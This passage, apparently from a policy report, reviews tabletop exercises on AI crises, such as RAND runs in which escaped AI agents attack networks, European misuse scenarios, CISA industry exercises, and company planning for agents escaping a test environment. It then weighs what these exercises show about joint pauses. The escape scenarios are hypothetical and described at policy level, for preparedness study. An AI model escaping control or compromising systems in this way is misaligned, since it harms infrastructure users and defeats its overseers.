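In every run, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should prepare to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in an international coalition. If the agents were acting on their own, the players wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Few countries could prepare to fight another while asking it for such close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first round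 could have ruined the best response in the second.

Some actions made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A joint pause might also make sense, if it were short and not too disruptive. All the companies could stop for a day and search their records before anyone knows whose agents have escaped.

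Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which could be turned off safely or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. They also wanted a back channel to China to be set up before a crisis begins. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary communications, which would seriously hamper any response plan that starts with a conference call.

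At least some players in every run also wanted to keep developing AI because they expected to need it for defence. The theoretical models mostly assume that greater danger makes a pause more attractive, but during an attack by AI agents, some officials might see a pause as disarming the defenders. A workable agreement would have to define which defensive work could continue, and that would be hard to do during an attack.

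Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran three later exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, that each put 15 to 20 senior European policymakers in charge (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

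The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They depended on the developer's account of the risk, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They also wanted help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow. They then lost most of their leverage when the open-weight model appeared, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep its abilities from criminals. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June 2026 order, which withdrew its models while comparable ones stayed on sale.

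Players ask for different capabilities in different scenarios. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), their proposals included better biological surveillance and monitoring of how AI capabilities spread. Such requests are useful for finding gaps, but players did not test whether the requested capabilities would help. RAND planned to give some of them to players in later runs, which would be a better test.

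### Exercises with AI companies

The RAND players decided what to ask of AI companies, but no scenario had the companies decide whether to stop together. Companies did attend the US government's first AI tabletop exercise with industry, on 13 June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia, with more than 50 experts. CISA said the next day that participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency.

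Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) noted that CISA kept the simulated incident secret at first. The agency later published the scenario, and the law firm Alston & Bird highlighted its AI-powered phishing and an attempt to trick an employee into installing a malicious AI model. People carry out these attacks, so the participants practised sharing information about a hacker more than stopping an escaped AI system.

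In a second exercise in 2024, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft guide to handling such incidents. CISA published the finished guide, which is voluntary, in January 2025. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, including finding weaknesses in response plans. The public record covers these aims in much more detail than what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell how well the companies worked together.

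The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a workshop on a scenario closer to an escape. *Responding to the Unknown* describes how participants had to respond quickly to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. Such ambiguity is realistic, since the early signs of the Hugging Face incident were also ambiguous.

AI companies now hold their own exercises. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that in October 2026, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately discussing what would happen after an AI catastrophe. One scenario was a swarm of agents escaping from a test environment. Much of the planning concerned how the public and politicians would react. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds that they discussed how to educate Congress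 afterwards.

A company can prepare its own staff this way, but its rivals don't learn from a private exercise how it would respond. Governments may hold a wider one. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), Japan's finance minister said on 16 October that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, intended to run tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance. Officials had not set a date.

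### How much weight can this evidence bear?

People remember and record successful cooperation more often than meetings that led nowhere. Suppose rivals tried to act together in 100 emergencies and succeeded in 20. If historians wrote about 15 of the successes but only five of the failures, three-quarters of the known cases would be successes, although the true rate was one in five. The Lehman meeting is well known only because a financial crisis followed.

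Voluntary limits in biology have failed too. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. He had worked largely in secret, so other scientists learned of it too late to stop him. A secret AI training run would be more like his experiment than like a grounded aircraft, because outsiders might not learn of it in time to intervene.

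Most of the fast decisions were also not purely voluntary. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in three days because they had the legal power to, and the bankers reached agreement in two days under Federal Reserve oversight. No such authority oversaw the biologists, who took one month to agree on the H5N1 pause and 13 months to call for the recombinant DNA pause. Frontier developers might have to act as fast as the regulators and bankers while relying on voluntary agreement as the biologists did, and none of these five cases shows anyone doing that.

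Exercises have a different weakness, because players face no real consequences. A player can shut down a data centre without harming a hospital that depends on it, or give up a lead over China without losing an election. People might cooperate more readily in a game than they would in reality, or take more risks because it is more interesting. So an agreement to pause in a simulation is weak evidence that real companies would do the same.

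The gaps in what players know and have available are stronger evidence, because higher stakes wouldn't close them. An official in a real crisis still wouldn't know which machines can be turned off safely or have a line of communication to Beijing. Experienced people ran into these gaps, and some of the same ones appeared in the summer of 2026. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a flaw was, and OpenAI's responders did not know what their colleagues had seen.

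Exercises could be more realistic if the companies actually stopped something. Five developers could each halt one small training job at a time an auditor announced that morning, while evaluators inside each company checked that it had stopped. This would cost little and would measure how long the companies took to approve the order, find every copy of the model and confirm to one another that it was no longer running. It wouldn't show whether they would give up a valuable lead, but a company that needs two days to find the right person to approve a joint stop can't carry one out in six hours.
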